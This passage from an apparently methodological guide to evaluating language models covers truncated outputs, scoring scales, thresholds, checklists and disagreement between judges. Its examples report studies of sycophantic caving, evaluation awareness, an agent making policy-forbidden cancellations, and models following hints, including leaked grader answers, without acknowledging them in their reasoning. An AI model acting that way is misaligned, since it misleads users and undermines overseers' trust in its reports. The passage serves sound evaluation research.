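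The treatment of empty runs also changes the order of two models. GPT-5.6-Luna leads Qwen3.8-27B by 3.6 points if empty runs count as failures, and trails it by 1.4 points if they are dropped. Luna's score is the same either way because it never reached the limit. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between the five passes (the 95% intervals were about 5 points either side of each score), so neither is good evidence that one model is better, although a leaderboard would still have ranked one above the other.

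Indirect evidence suggests that most of the 35 empty runs were on problems the model could solve. When instances of Qwen3.8-27B shared the work, they solved the corresponding problem in 28 of the 35 cases (80%), compared with 92.4% over all 500 runs, so these problems were harder than average. This doesn't show that the single-call runs would have succeeded with more tokens, because the shared set-up also splits up the problem and tests some of the programs.

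The study's main result holds however cut-off outputs are handled. Sharing the work raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 66.8% to 92.4%, a gain of 25.6 points. The gain is 22.4 points over the single call with the longer limit, and 20.6 points over the single call with empty runs dropped. Truncation may account for a few points of the gain, but most of it has another cause.

The Claude Fable 5 row shows why researchers should record why an output was empty. Six of its nine empty runs were safety refusals, which the 92.1% figure excludes as missing data. Excluding only the other three would have given 90.9%. In an evaluation of refusals, excluding every empty output could remove the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

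### Screening for truncation effects

Evaluations with many models and prompt sets need a quick way to find the results that truncation may have affected. One screening rule flags a cell (one model under one condition) if |*r* × Δ| is 0.04 or more, where *r* is the truncation rate and Δ is the gap between the pass rates of incomplete and complete outputs.

The product has a simple meaning. Let *q* be the pass rate that the evaluator gives to the incomplete outputs as they stand, so that Δ = *q* − *p*. Then:

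rate over all outputs = (1 − *r*)*p* + *rq*

rate with incomplete outputs dropped = *p*

difference = (1 − *r*)*p* + *rq* − *p* = *r*(*q* − *p*) = *r* × Δ

The rule therefore flags a cell when dropping the incomplete outputs would change its score by at least 4 percentage points. In the two-model example, if the evaluator fails every incomplete answer, *r* × Δ is −0.031 for A and −0.21 for B, so the rule flags only B. The rule can never flag a cell with a truncation rate below 4%, because Δ cannot exceed 1.

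The same arithmetic reproduces the coding results if *r* is the share of runs without code. For Qwen3.8-27B at 128,000 tokens, *r* is 7% and the gap is 71.8 points. Their product is 5.0 points, which matches the difference between 66.8% and 71.8%. The rule would flag this cell. At 250,000 tokens, *r* is 4.2% and the product is 3.1 points, so the cell would pass.

This is a useful check on whether it matters if incomplete outputs are counted or dropped. It doesn't bound the error from truncation, because neither *p* nor *q* contains information about how those outputs would have ended. The longer limit in the coding study raised the score by 3.2 points, which neither product would have predicted.

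A cell can pass the screen and still have a large error. Suppose a model reaches the limit in 300 of 1,000 answers to harmful requests. A judge finds compliance in 140 of the 700 complete answers and in 60 of the 300 incomplete ones. Both rates are 20%, so Δ is zero and the rule does not flag the cell. But the other 240 incomplete answers might all have gone on to comply, which would make the true rate 44%.

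The screen can also flag a harmless cell. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers to mathematics problems reach the limit without a result, and 720 of the other 900 are correct. The product is −0.08, twice the threshold. But if the model was stuck in a loop in all 100, no practical limit would have helped, and it is right to count them as failures and report 72%.

It is therefore worth reporting both *r* × Δ and *r*, which limits how much the missing text could matter. If *r* is large, researchers should continue a sample of the incomplete outputs to the end, whether or not the cell was flagged.

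### Unequal truncation between conditions

Two prompts may produce different results partly because outputs are cut off more often under one than the other. This could also have happened with the renamed specifications in *ALIAS*. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) had to rule out this explanation when studying sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give way when a user disagrees with it.

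Gupta and colleagues examined SycEval, a benchmark in which a model answers a question, a scripted user objects, and a judge records whether the model caves. The objection includes an instruction to reply concisely, which they moved, word for word, to the original question. On the questions that both models answered, this change lowered caving in Llama-3.1-8B by 6.1 points relative to Qwen3-4B.

For Qwen3-4B, however, 21.0% of replies reached the output limit with the instruction in one position and 37.7% with it in the other. A reply that stops before it states an answer counts as not caving, so the difference in truncation could by itself have produced a difference in caving. The two models' truncation gaps differed by about 13 points. If 30% of the incomplete replies would have caved but were counted as not caving, this would have shifted the comparison by about 4 points, roughly two-thirds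 of the measured effect.

Bounds are of little help here. With over a fifth of replies unknown in one condition and over a third in the other, they would allow a large effect in either direction. The researchers instead used a regression, which asks whether the questions with the largest differences in truncation also had the largest differences in caving:

difference in caving = *a* + *b* × (difference in truncation) + error

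Each question is one data point. The slope *b* shows how much measured caving changes with truncation, and *a* estimates the effect that would remain if truncation were equal. If incomplete replies were hiding a lot of caving, measured caving should fall most on the questions where truncation rose most, so *b* should be clearly negative.

The slope was indistinguishable from zero (p-value 0.87), and adjusting for truncation changed the estimate only from −6.14 to −6.29 points. This is reasonable evidence that truncation did not create the effect, but not proof, because noisy data can also produce a high p-value. A confidence interval for *b* would show how large a truncation effect the data still allow. The regression also could not separate the effect of truncation from that of the prompt if truncation rose by the same amount on every question.

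In two further conditions, which had no instruction to be concise, Qwen3-4B reached the limit in 88.5% and 89.8% of its replies. Gupta and colleagues excluded both from their comparisons for this model. A comparison would have been unsafe even with nearly equal truncation rates, because only about one reply in ten was complete.

The measured caving rates in those conditions were 35.6% and 38.3%. If every incomplete reply had counted as not caving, the rates could not have exceeded 11.5% and 10.2%. So either the judge counted some incomplete replies as caving, or the average excluded some replies. A methods section with only the rule "truncated replies count as failures" may not describe what the evaluator did, and cross-tabulating labels against completion would reveal the discrepancy.

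People also have trouble judging incomplete replies. Four annotators labelled 48 replies from the study as correct, incorrect or erroneous. Their average kappa was 0.63 on the 38 complete replies and 0.14 on the ten that had reached the limit. Ten replies are too few for a precise figure, but the drop supports treating such replies as unknown unless the answer is already clear, since more annotators could not supply the missing ending.

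### Text shortened before scoring

If a pipeline shortens complete outputs before scoring, the truncation rate from the generation log will not include them, so researchers need to count them separately. This problem is usually easy to investigate. If the full text is on disk, they can score it without running the model again.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) included such a check in a study of tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent, a model that can use tools, talks to a customer and can change records in a database. Im ran 2,160 of these conversations and had a judge read each transcript and mark it pass or fail. In 11 conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that did not qualify. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the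 version of the test.

The judge still passed 10 or 11 of the 11 incorrect conversations when it received the full transcript, so missing text, which could have hidden a cancellation, does not explain most of its errors. Adding the policy document did not help this judge either. A stronger model passed 6 of the 11. When it was also given the policy document, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct conversations.

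Im also used a rule that called no model and only compared whether the task required a change to the database with whether one had occurred. It caught all 11. Whether a change was required came from the benchmark's answer key, which a company monitoring real conversations would not have. Still, the result shows that the forbidden changes were detectable, and that restoring the missing text was not enough for the judge to detect them.

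Eleven conversations are a small sample, and they all involve one kind of error, so the full transcript might have changed other verdicts. Repeating the judgement could not have replaced this check, because a judge that receives the same shortened text twice can easily make the same mistake twice. The judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of conversations, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2%.

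In another part of the same study, Im tested safeguards that reviewed a proposed database change before the agent carried it out. The safeguards were given a digest of the evidence. In the conversations that Im traced, the digest had left out details such as the status of the order and the fact that the customer had proved their identity, and the safeguards then rejected valid requests. The amount of text removed matters less than whether it contained the facts the decision depends on, so a check on shortened input should include cases where those facts appear late or only once.

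Judges may disagree about how to score a visibly unfinished answer. One might mark it down for ending abruptly, while another scores only the sentences that are there. The effect can also depend on what the judges are asked to score. A missing ending will probably lower a score for completeness, but it could raise a score for accuracy, because a shorter answer has less room for mistakes.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) includes a check for the effect of truncated answers in its procedure for choosing a model to coach dental hygiene students. Five judges scored two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on seven measures of quality. The researchers compared the models separately under each judge, with and without the truncated answers.

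Granite scored higher in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and measure, but all 35 used the same answers, so any incomplete answers from Qwen3-8B could lower its score under many judges at once. DeShong and colleagues concluded that their preference for Granite depended partly on truncated Qwen3-8B outputs, and under their decision rule the two models did not differ clearly on any measure. No dental expert had graded the answers, so the comparison could not show which judges handled the incomplete ones correctly. Completing Qwen3-8B's answers and scoring them again would test the two models better than adding a sixth judge.

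## Choosing the scoring scale and the threshold

Once the evaluator has the complete text, researchers have to decide what kind of score it should give. The usual options are a yes/no question, a short scale with a definition for each value, a 0–100 scale, and a checklist of yes/no questions. If the scale has more than two values, researchers also need a threshold to report a rate.

### What each scale records

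| Scale | What it records | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no | whether the answer crosses one line | how far past the line it goes |
| Short anchored scale, such as 1–5 | which of a few described levels fits best | differences within a level |
| 0–100 | the evaluator's impression of degree | a shared meaning for most of the scores |
| Checklist | which requirements the answer meets | how much each one matters, and anything not on the list |

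A yes/no question also has a threshold, which is set by its wording. A fake review that comes with a warning counts as a yes for "Did the model write a fake review?" but as a no for "Did the model write a fake review without any warning?" To change the threshold later, researchers have to score every answer again, whereas with a graded scale they only change a number in the analysis.

A short anchored scale distinguishes levels of response, but averaging the scores can hide the differences. Suppose 0 means the model refused to write a review, 1 means it gave general tips, 2 means it wrote part of a review, and 3 means it wrote a complete one. A model that always gives tips has a mean of 1, but so does a model that refuses two-thirds of the time and otherwise writes a complete review. The mean also gives the step from refusal to tips the same weight as the step from a partial review to a complete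 one, although the anchors don't justify this. Reporting the share of answers at each level avoids both problems.

A 0–100 scale offers 101 whole-number scores, but a judge may use only a few of them. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), a judge scored how strongly a model's text showed awareness of being tested, and the scores bunched at 0 and about 98. For Olmo3-7B Think, 57.6% of the scores were above zero and the mean over all outputs was 56.7, so the average non-zero score was about 98. A scale used this way records little more than yes or no, and moving the threshold from 20 to 80 would hardly change the share of outputs counted as showing awareness. Counting how often each score occurs is a quick way to see how many values the judge uses.

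### How the threshold changes the result

Suppose a judge scores two models' answers from 0 to 100 for how fully they comply with harmful requests. Every answer from model A scores 45. Half of model B's answers score 0 and half score 80. A has the higher mean, 45 against 40. But with a threshold of 50, B complies in half of its answers and A in none. With a threshold of 30, A complies in all of its answers and B still in half.

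The mean and the rates are connected:

mean score = ∫ (share of answers scoring at least *t*) d*t*, for *t* from 0 to 100

For A, the share is 100% up to 45 and zero above it, so the area under the curve is 45. For B, the share is 50% up to 80 and zero above it, so the area is 40. The mean is this area, while the result at a given threshold is the curve's height at that point. If one model's curve is higher everywhere, the choice of threshold doesn't affect the order. Here the curves cross at 45, so A ranks higher at thresholds up to 45 and B ranks higher at thresholds above 45 and up to 80.

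Whether the mean score or a threshold is more useful depends on how the harm arises. If an answer that scores 45 contains nothing usable and one that scores 80 contains working instructions, a threshold of 50 is more relevant. For a behaviour like flattery, where many mild cases may add up, the mean or a lower threshold could be more informative.

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, measured how the choice of threshold affected which reports passed, using reports about security weaknesses in synthetic cloud systems. They built the systems and planted the errors in the reports, so they knew which reports were correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored each report from 1 to 5 on a generic quality scale. Among reports that left out a planted weakness, 95.8% passed at a threshold of 3, 58.3% at 4 and none at 5. However, the threshold of 5 also failed 44% of the correct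 reports. With two other judges, it failed 21% and 88% of them, because judges differ in how readily they give the top score.

When researchers collect several answers to each prompt, the rule for combining them can matter as much as the threshold. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants misuse stored facts about their users, for example by bringing a user's school days into a medical question. A response failed if it scored 3 or more on a 1–5 scale, and a test case failed if any of its three responses failed. On the cases about irrelevant memories, Llama 4 Maverick failed 32.0% with one response each and 59.0% under the any-of-three rule. If its responses had failed independently, the any-of-three rate would have been about 69% (1 − 0.68³), so the failures must have clustered on certain cases.

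The any-of-three rule also changed the ranking of some models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed slightly less often than GPT-4o with one response (6.5% against 7.0%) but more often with three (18.0% against 13.0%). The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so this is weak evidence about which model fails more often.

Scores that are nearly right can still fall on the wrong side of a threshold. An annotator scored 52 responses on irrelevant memories, and the PersistBench judge came within one point on 46 of them. The pass/fail labels matched on only 41. The scores differed by more than one point on 6 responses, so at least 5 of the 11 label mismatches came from cases where one gave a 2 and the other a 3. Agreement within one point is therefore poor evidence that a rate based on a threshold is accurate, especially when many scores are close to the threshold.

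The safest approach is to choose the threshold before looking at the results and to describe it in words, such as "contains at least part of a usable review". Without such a description, readers cannot tell whether a threshold of 60 out of 100 is sensible. Reporting the rates at a slightly higher and a slightly lower threshold takes almost no extra work, since the scores already exist.

The direction of the scale also needs to be clear. The PersistBench paper describes a three-point scale for helpful uses of memory in which 1 means full use and 3 means none, but elsewhere it says 3 means full use. It counts a score of 2 or more as a failure, so a reader who applied that rule to the second description would count every success as a failure.

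### Checklists and all-or-nothing scoring

A checklist replaces one broad judgement with several narrow ones, and a rule then combines the answers. The strictest rule passes an output only if it passes every check. Asgari and colleagues show how harsh this can be with an example of ten checks that each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs. Each check looks accurate on its own, but if the errors are independent, the share of good outputs that pass all ten is:

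0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The other 40% fail because each check gives a good output another chance to fail by mistake. This figure assumes that the checks make errors independently. If all ten wrongly failed the same 5% of good outputs, 95% would still pass, and if no two ever wrongly failed the same output, only 50% would. For 95% to pass with independent errors, each check could wrongly fail only about 0.5% of good outputs.

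The independence assumption worked well for the security reports. Asgari and colleagues multiplied the pass rates of the individual checks for each synthetic system, and the product was within 2 points of the actual pass rate across 12 versions of the checklist.

However, a longer checklist does not always reject more correct reports. The first two of six checks that the researchers wrote by hand passed 95.8% of correct reports and caught 52.1% of flawed ones. All six together passed the same share of correct reports and caught every flawed one. The four extra checks almost never failed a correct report. Twelve checks written by a model passed only 4.2% of correct reports, mostly because they required content that was not part of the task, such as advice on fixing the weakness.

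The combination rule can be relaxed by allowing one failed check. In the ten-check example, this raises the share of good outputs that pass from 60% to about 91%:

0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.91

For another set of model-written checks, the same change raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%, while three rounds of rewording had no effect. However, an output with a serious flaw now passes if only one check detects the flaw. If some flaws are unacceptable on their own, it makes sense to require the checks for them and allow a failure only among the rest.

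Asgari and colleagues found a similar effect on answers and summaries from RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators had marked claims that the source text did not support. A judge that gave a single overall verdict passed 80.6% of the faithful outputs and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. With a ten-item checklist, it passed 41.2% and caught 95.0%. When the judge read the same ten requirements as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful outputs, so most of the extra strictness came from letting a single "no" fail an output. All the judges were Claude models, and a Claude model also wrote the generated checks, so results with other models might differ.

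For a checklist of harmful features, the same arithmetic can make the reported rate too high or too low. If one "yes" is enough to flag an answer, ten checks that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless answers will together flag about 40% of them. If an answer is flagged only when every check returns "yes", the misses accumulate and the reported rate will be too low.

An error rate of 5% per check may also be optimistic. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on single yes/no checks of whether a response followed an instruction. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases, was 84.4% on the easier subset and 56.0% on the harder one, where guessing would give 50%. These figures overstate the errors on ordinary checklists, because the researchers had discarded every check on which four models agreed at once. They are still a good reason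 to measure each check's errors before combining ten of them. The study also found that judges were more accurate when they answered one check at a time than when they answered the whole list together.

In 2022, researchers reported that some abilities were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the choice of metric had produced many of these jumps. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that gets each token right with probability *p* gets credit for a five-token answer with probability *p*⁵, assuming independent errors. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Metrics that gave partial credit to the same outputs showed much smoother progress.

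Later replies qualified this argument. Jason Wei, an author of the 2022 work, objected in a blog post that a fully correct answer is often what people want. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with continuous metrics. All-or-nothing scoring is therefore only one possible cause of a jump. An evaluation that counts only complete, working instructions should also record how many steps were correct, because the overall success rate may stay near zero while a model steadily improves at each step.

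### Agreement with people on three scales

One way to choose a scale is to test which one brings model judges closest to human scores. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six judge models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on all three scales. The researchers averaged the human and model scores separately for each item, then compared the two sets of averages using the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is lower when one group scores consistently higher than the other.

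| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (general questions) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

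The 0–5 scale had the highest agreement overall and on four of the six benchmarks, but the task mattered much more than the scale. With 25 items per benchmark, the differences within a row are uncertain, and the overall gap between 0–5 and 0–100 is only 0.013. When Li and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash at four sampling temperatures, its agreement with people on the 0–100 scale varied between 0.704 and 0.784 without a clear trend. Agreement varies more for a single judge than for an average of six judges, but the gap is still a weak reason to prefer one scale over the other.

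A low ICC does not always mean large errors. On MT-Bench with the 0–5 scale, the human and judge averages differed by 8.5% of the scale's range, less than the 10.2% on sentence similarity, where the ICC was far higher. The ICC compares disagreement with the differences between items, so it can be low because most of the items deserve similar scores. Conversely, the ICC of 0.853 for all 150 items covers very different tasks, and the differences between them can raise it, so it is weak evidence of how well the judges would do on summaries alone.

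Li and colleagues tested the effect of the numerical range, not of the number of available values, because both people and judges could give fractional scores on every scale. A score of 3.7 out of 5 is as precise as 74 out of 100, and with one decimal place, a 0–5 scale has 51 possible scores. The study therefore does not support using scales with few values. To test granularity, researchers could keep the range at 0–5 and compare whole numbers with scores to one decimal place.

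The study also tested whether each judge was consistent with itself when only the scale changed. After all scores were converted to a range from 0 to 1, the average ICC across the three scales was 0.949 on ToxiGen but 0.740 on MT-Bench. Some of this inconsistency probably comes from sampling rather than the scale, because the judges ran at a temperature of 1 and might have given different scores on a rerun. Even so, it is risky to convert a threshold of 3 out of 5 into 60 out of 100 and expect the same rate, particularly for open-ended answers.

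### Why exact agreement favours coarse scales

Pulipaka and colleagues chose their five-point scale by testing how well judges agreed. Three judge models scored 30 samples on scales with 5 to 10 points. All three gave the same score to 40.0% of samples on the five-point scale and 13.3% on the ten-point scale.

Comparing scoring scales by exact agreement between judges favours coarse scales. Suppose three judges score an answer 7, 8 and 8 out of 10. Merging 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on gives a five-point scale on which all three scores become 4. Scores that already matched still match, so merging can only raise exact agreement or leave it unchanged. Judges using a scale with a single value would always agree, but their scores would contain no information.

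Pulipaka and colleagues also measured agreement after grouping the scores into broader buckets, which should remove part of this advantage. Agreement was still highest on the five-point scale, at 21 of the 30 samples, compared with 20 on the seven-point scale and 19 on the ten-point scale. A result of 21 out of 30 has a 95% interval of roughly 52% to 83%, so these differences are too small to justify choosing one scale over another. The variance between judges, adjusted for the length of the scale, was also lowest on the five-point scale, at 0.073 compared with 0.080 on the seven-point scale.

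Agreement between judges doesn't show that the scores are right, though five points may well be a sensible choice. One of the three judges, DeepSeek-R1, matched human scores least often of six candidate judges in a separate comparison. A more useful test would take pairs of answers where people agree that one shows more of the behaviour, and count how often the judge scores that answer higher. If ties count as half, a scale with a single value gets only 50%, so making a scale coarser doesn't by itself improve the result.

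### One judge model with two scoring prompts

The scores that bunched at 0 and 98 come from a study by Heidari and colleagues of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They gave models 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and collected three outputs per prompt. GPT-5.4 scored the outputs from 0 to 3 for signs of this awareness. With a changed scoring prompt, it then rescored 30,000 of them, from ten models and training stages, on a scale from 0 to 100.

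The Olmo3 models appear at several stages of training. "Base" is the model before any further training, "SFT" is the version trained on example answers, and "Think" is the final version, trained to reason before answering.

| Model | Above zero, 0–3 prompt | Above zero, 0–100 prompt | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 3.1% | 0.06 |
| Olmo3-7B Base | 0.5% | 9.2% | 0.09 |
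| Olmo3-7B SFT | 3.7% | 66.8% | 0.03 |
| Olmo3-7B Think | 3.2% | 57.6% | 0.04 |
| Olmo3-32B SFT | 3.4% | 63.9% | 0.03 |
| Olmo3-32B Think | 6.1% | 59.8% | 0.06 |

The 0–3 prompt gave a score above zero to about 3–6% of outputs from all the Olmo3 versions with further training, while the 0–100 prompt did so for 57–67%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was at most 0.09 for every model and stage. The ranking of models also changed. Qwen3-8B showed more awareness than Olmo3-7B Think with the 0–3 prompt but far less with the 0–100 prompt.

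The two prompts flagged very different sets of outputs, even where the rates looked similar. The published rates and raw agreement are enough to calculate the overlap. For Qwen3-8B, the 0–3 prompt flagged about 163 of 3,000 outputs and the 0–100 prompt flagged about 93, but only about 12 outputs were flagged by both. For Olmo3-7B Think, the 0–100 prompt flagged roughly 89 of the 97 outputs that the 0–3 prompt flagged, and more than 1,600 others.

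The researchers list four differences between the prompts.

| Difference | 0–3 prompt | 0–100 prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | four possible scores | any whole number from 0 to 100 |
| Tie rule | choose the lower score if uncertain | none |
| Anchors | a description of every score | only the two ends described |
| Meaning of the maximum | the model changes its answer because it believes it is being evaluated | explicit or strong awareness |

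The published prompts differ in at least two other ways. Only the 0–3 prompt tells the judge not to count ordinary caution or careful reasoning unless the text links it to being tested or watched. One prompt also describes the text as the model's "internal thinking", and the other describes it as the "final answer".

Because all these features changed together, the results can't show that the finer scale caused the difference, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge. A finer scale could raise the share of scores above zero if the judge gave scores like 5 or 10 to faint hints that would get a 0 on a coarse scale. But most of the extra scores were close to 98, so such low scores explain very little of the gap.

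The missing exclusion and anchors are more likely causes. Heidari and colleagues read 80 outputs that scored 0 with the 0–3 prompt and at least 75 with the other. Only four explicitly referred to evaluation. Most of the others discussed the role or instructions the model had been given, such as how a supermarket manager should answer a customer. The 0–3 prompt is probably closer to the intended meaning in these cases. However, the researchers did not read outputs with the opposite pattern, and for Qwen3-8B about 150 of the 163 outputs flagged on the 0–3 scale scored zero on the other.

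### Separating the effects of the prompt

To find out which difference mattered, researchers would need to test prompts that combine the features in other ways. The tie rule, the anchors, the meaning of the maximum and the exclusion each have two versions. The scale needs three: 0–3, 0–100 with every whole number allowed, and 0–100 with only 0, 33, 67 and 100 allowed. Comparing 0–3 with the four-value version of 0–100 would isolate the effect of the numerical range. Comparing the two versions of 0–100 would isolate the effect of the number of available values.

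This gives 3 × 2⁴ = 48 prompts, all of which should describe the text in the same way. The judge would score the same 600 outputs (300 from Olmo3 and 300 from Qwen3) with each prompt. This would take 28,800 judge calls, slightly fewer than the second round of scoring in the original study.

The effect of the exclusion, for example, is the average rate across the 24 prompts without it minus the average across the 24 with it. Each average contains every combination of the other features equally often, so their effects cancel out. Zero means "no awareness" in every version, so the share of scores above zero is a reasonable common measure. The full distribution of scores is also worth comparing, because the share above zero changes equally whether a score rises from 0 to 2 or from 0 to 98.

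Averages can hide an interaction between the exclusion and the anchors. The exclusion may matter a lot when the prompt describes only the ends of the scale but very little when every score has a detailed anchor. The researchers should therefore also compare the rates for all four combinations. Running a few of the prompts twice would show how much the rate changes when the prompt stays the same.

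If 48 prompts are too many, a smaller experiment can start from the two original prompts and change one feature at a time in each. The most informative first pair would be adding the exclusion to the 0–100 prompt and removing it from the 0–3 prompt. If adding it cut the rate on Olmo3 from about 60% to near 5%, but removing it hardly changed the rate, the exclusion would be sufficient to prevent the high scores but not necessary, because the other features of the 0–3 prompt would prevent them without it.

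### Which conclusion survived

The main text of the study gives little sign of this disagreement. The researchers report there that they repeated the scoring from 0 to 100 to check their choice of scale, and that there was "not much variance" in the findings or their interpretation. The roughly ten- to twentyfold differences for the Olmo3 models after further training are in the appendix. Someone reading only the main text could reasonably conclude that the low rate of stated awareness (at least 93.9% of outputs from each main model scored 0) did not depend on the scoring prompt.

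That low rate may still be right, since few of the 80 outputs mentioned evaluation. But its support comes from reading those outputs and from a stricter definition of awareness, not from agreement between the two prompts. A smaller finding held up only in part. The main text reports that awareness in the larger Olmo3 model rose at the final stage of training, from 3.8% to 6.1% with the 0–3 prompt. It also rose with the 0–100 prompt, from 56.7% to 59.8%. But the final version scored above zero more often than the SFT version with the 0–3 prompt (6.1% against 3.4%) and less often with the 0–100 prompt (59.8% against 63.9%). With both prompts, measured awareness was much higher after SFT than in the base models.

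The conclusion that held under both scoring scales was that there is at most a weak link between a model's internal state and its text. Heidari and colleagues built a probe that scored how much the model's internal state resembled its state when a prompt mentioned an evaluator, then tested whether prompts with higher probe scores led to outputs with higher awareness scores. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in absolute value with the 0–3 prompt and did not exceed 0.17 with the 0–100 prompt, which they tested on four models. In most cases, random directions in the model's internal state did about as well as the probe.

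Agreement between two scoring prompts is less reassuring when the relationship is weak in both than when it is strong in both, because scores that are mostly noise will have almost no correlation with anything. The study's strongest positive result on stated awareness came from only one scoring prompt, which used a scale from 0 to 3. On that scale, pushing a model's internal state towards the evaluation side raised the average awareness score by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model.

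## Choosing the evaluator

In Heidari and colleagues' study, one judge model gave very different results with two scoring prompts. Changing the evaluator can have just as large an effect, even if every evaluator gets the same text and the same behaviour to detect.

### Causes of disagreement

Every evaluator combines a definition of the behaviour with a way of applying it, and either can be wrong. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate problems. They give the deliberately absurd example of a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". A string-matching rule could apply that definition perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

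| Cause of disagreement | Example | What helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different definitions | one evaluator counts every answer without a refusal, another counts only usable instructions | a clearer definition |
| Mistakes | an evaluator misses instructions late in an answer | a better evaluator |
| Sensitivity to style | a judge passes harmful content because it reads like a story | a better evaluator |
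| Own-family preference | a judge gives higher scores to models from its own developer | a better judge, or one from another developer |
| Change of version | the provider updates the judge between two measurements | one fixed version for all outputs |

Two judges that use different definitions of a behaviour would disagree on every answer that meets only one of the definitions, even if both judges were flawless. Switching to a better version of a judge can also raise the reported rate when the tested model is the same, because the new version catches cases that the old one missed.

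Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models break OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and clearly be allowed for two. Counting compliant responses would therefore give the wrong rate of policy violations, even if the judge identified them without error.

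### Three classifiers on 10,276 cases

The most detailed comparison of evaluators concerns the reasoning that models write before they answer. Researchers want to know whether this text reveals what influenced the answer. One test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, an evaluator checks whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The model's faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

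Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open models with 498 questions. With the five types of hint used in the comparison, models switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested in 10,276 cases. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) then applied three classifiers to exactly these cases:

- A set of 38 text patterns, matching phrases like "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4%.
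- A two-stage pipeline found one in 82.6%. It used the same patterns first, then sent the unmatched cases to three language models, which decided by majority vote.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

The 95% interval was 81.9% to 83.3% for the pipeline and 68.8% to 70.6% for Sonnet. Each interval is less than two points wide, but changing the classifier moved the rate by 12.9 points.

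The largest gap for a single model was 30.6 percentage points, for Qwen3.5-27B, which acknowledged the hint in 98.9% of its cases according to the pipeline and 68.3% according to Sonnet. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 94.8% and 74.8%. An earlier study by other researchers had reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, but it also used a different prompt and model version, so the classifier may explain only part of the difference.

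Agreement depended heavily on the type of hint. Sycophancy hints gave someone's opinion, consistency hints claimed that the model had chosen the option before, and metadata hints placed the answer in data attached to the question. Grader hints exposed the answer in grading code, and unethical hints offered improperly obtained information.

| Hint type | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet | Only pipeline found it | Only Sonnet found it | Cohen's kappa |
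| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 2,046 | 722 | 0.28 |

The table leaves out the text patterns because their published rates by hint type average about 82% when weighted by the number of cases, which doesn't match the overall rate of 74.4%. The other two columns are consistent with their totals.

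For sycophancy hints, the pipeline found an acknowledgement in all but two of the 1,097 cases in which Sonnet found one. Kappa was still only 0.06, which normally suggests that two evaluators have almost nothing in common. It is misleading here because the pipeline found acknowledgements in 97.3% of all cases and Sonnet in only 53.9%. With rates that far apart, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.064, even without the two exceptions.

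For grader hints, by contrast, the two classifiers' overall rates differ by only 2.9 points, although they disagreed on 543 cases, or 19%. Most of those disagreements cancelled out in the total, but they might not for a single model or a different set of questions. Similar overall rates are therefore weak evidence that two evaluators are interchangeable.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

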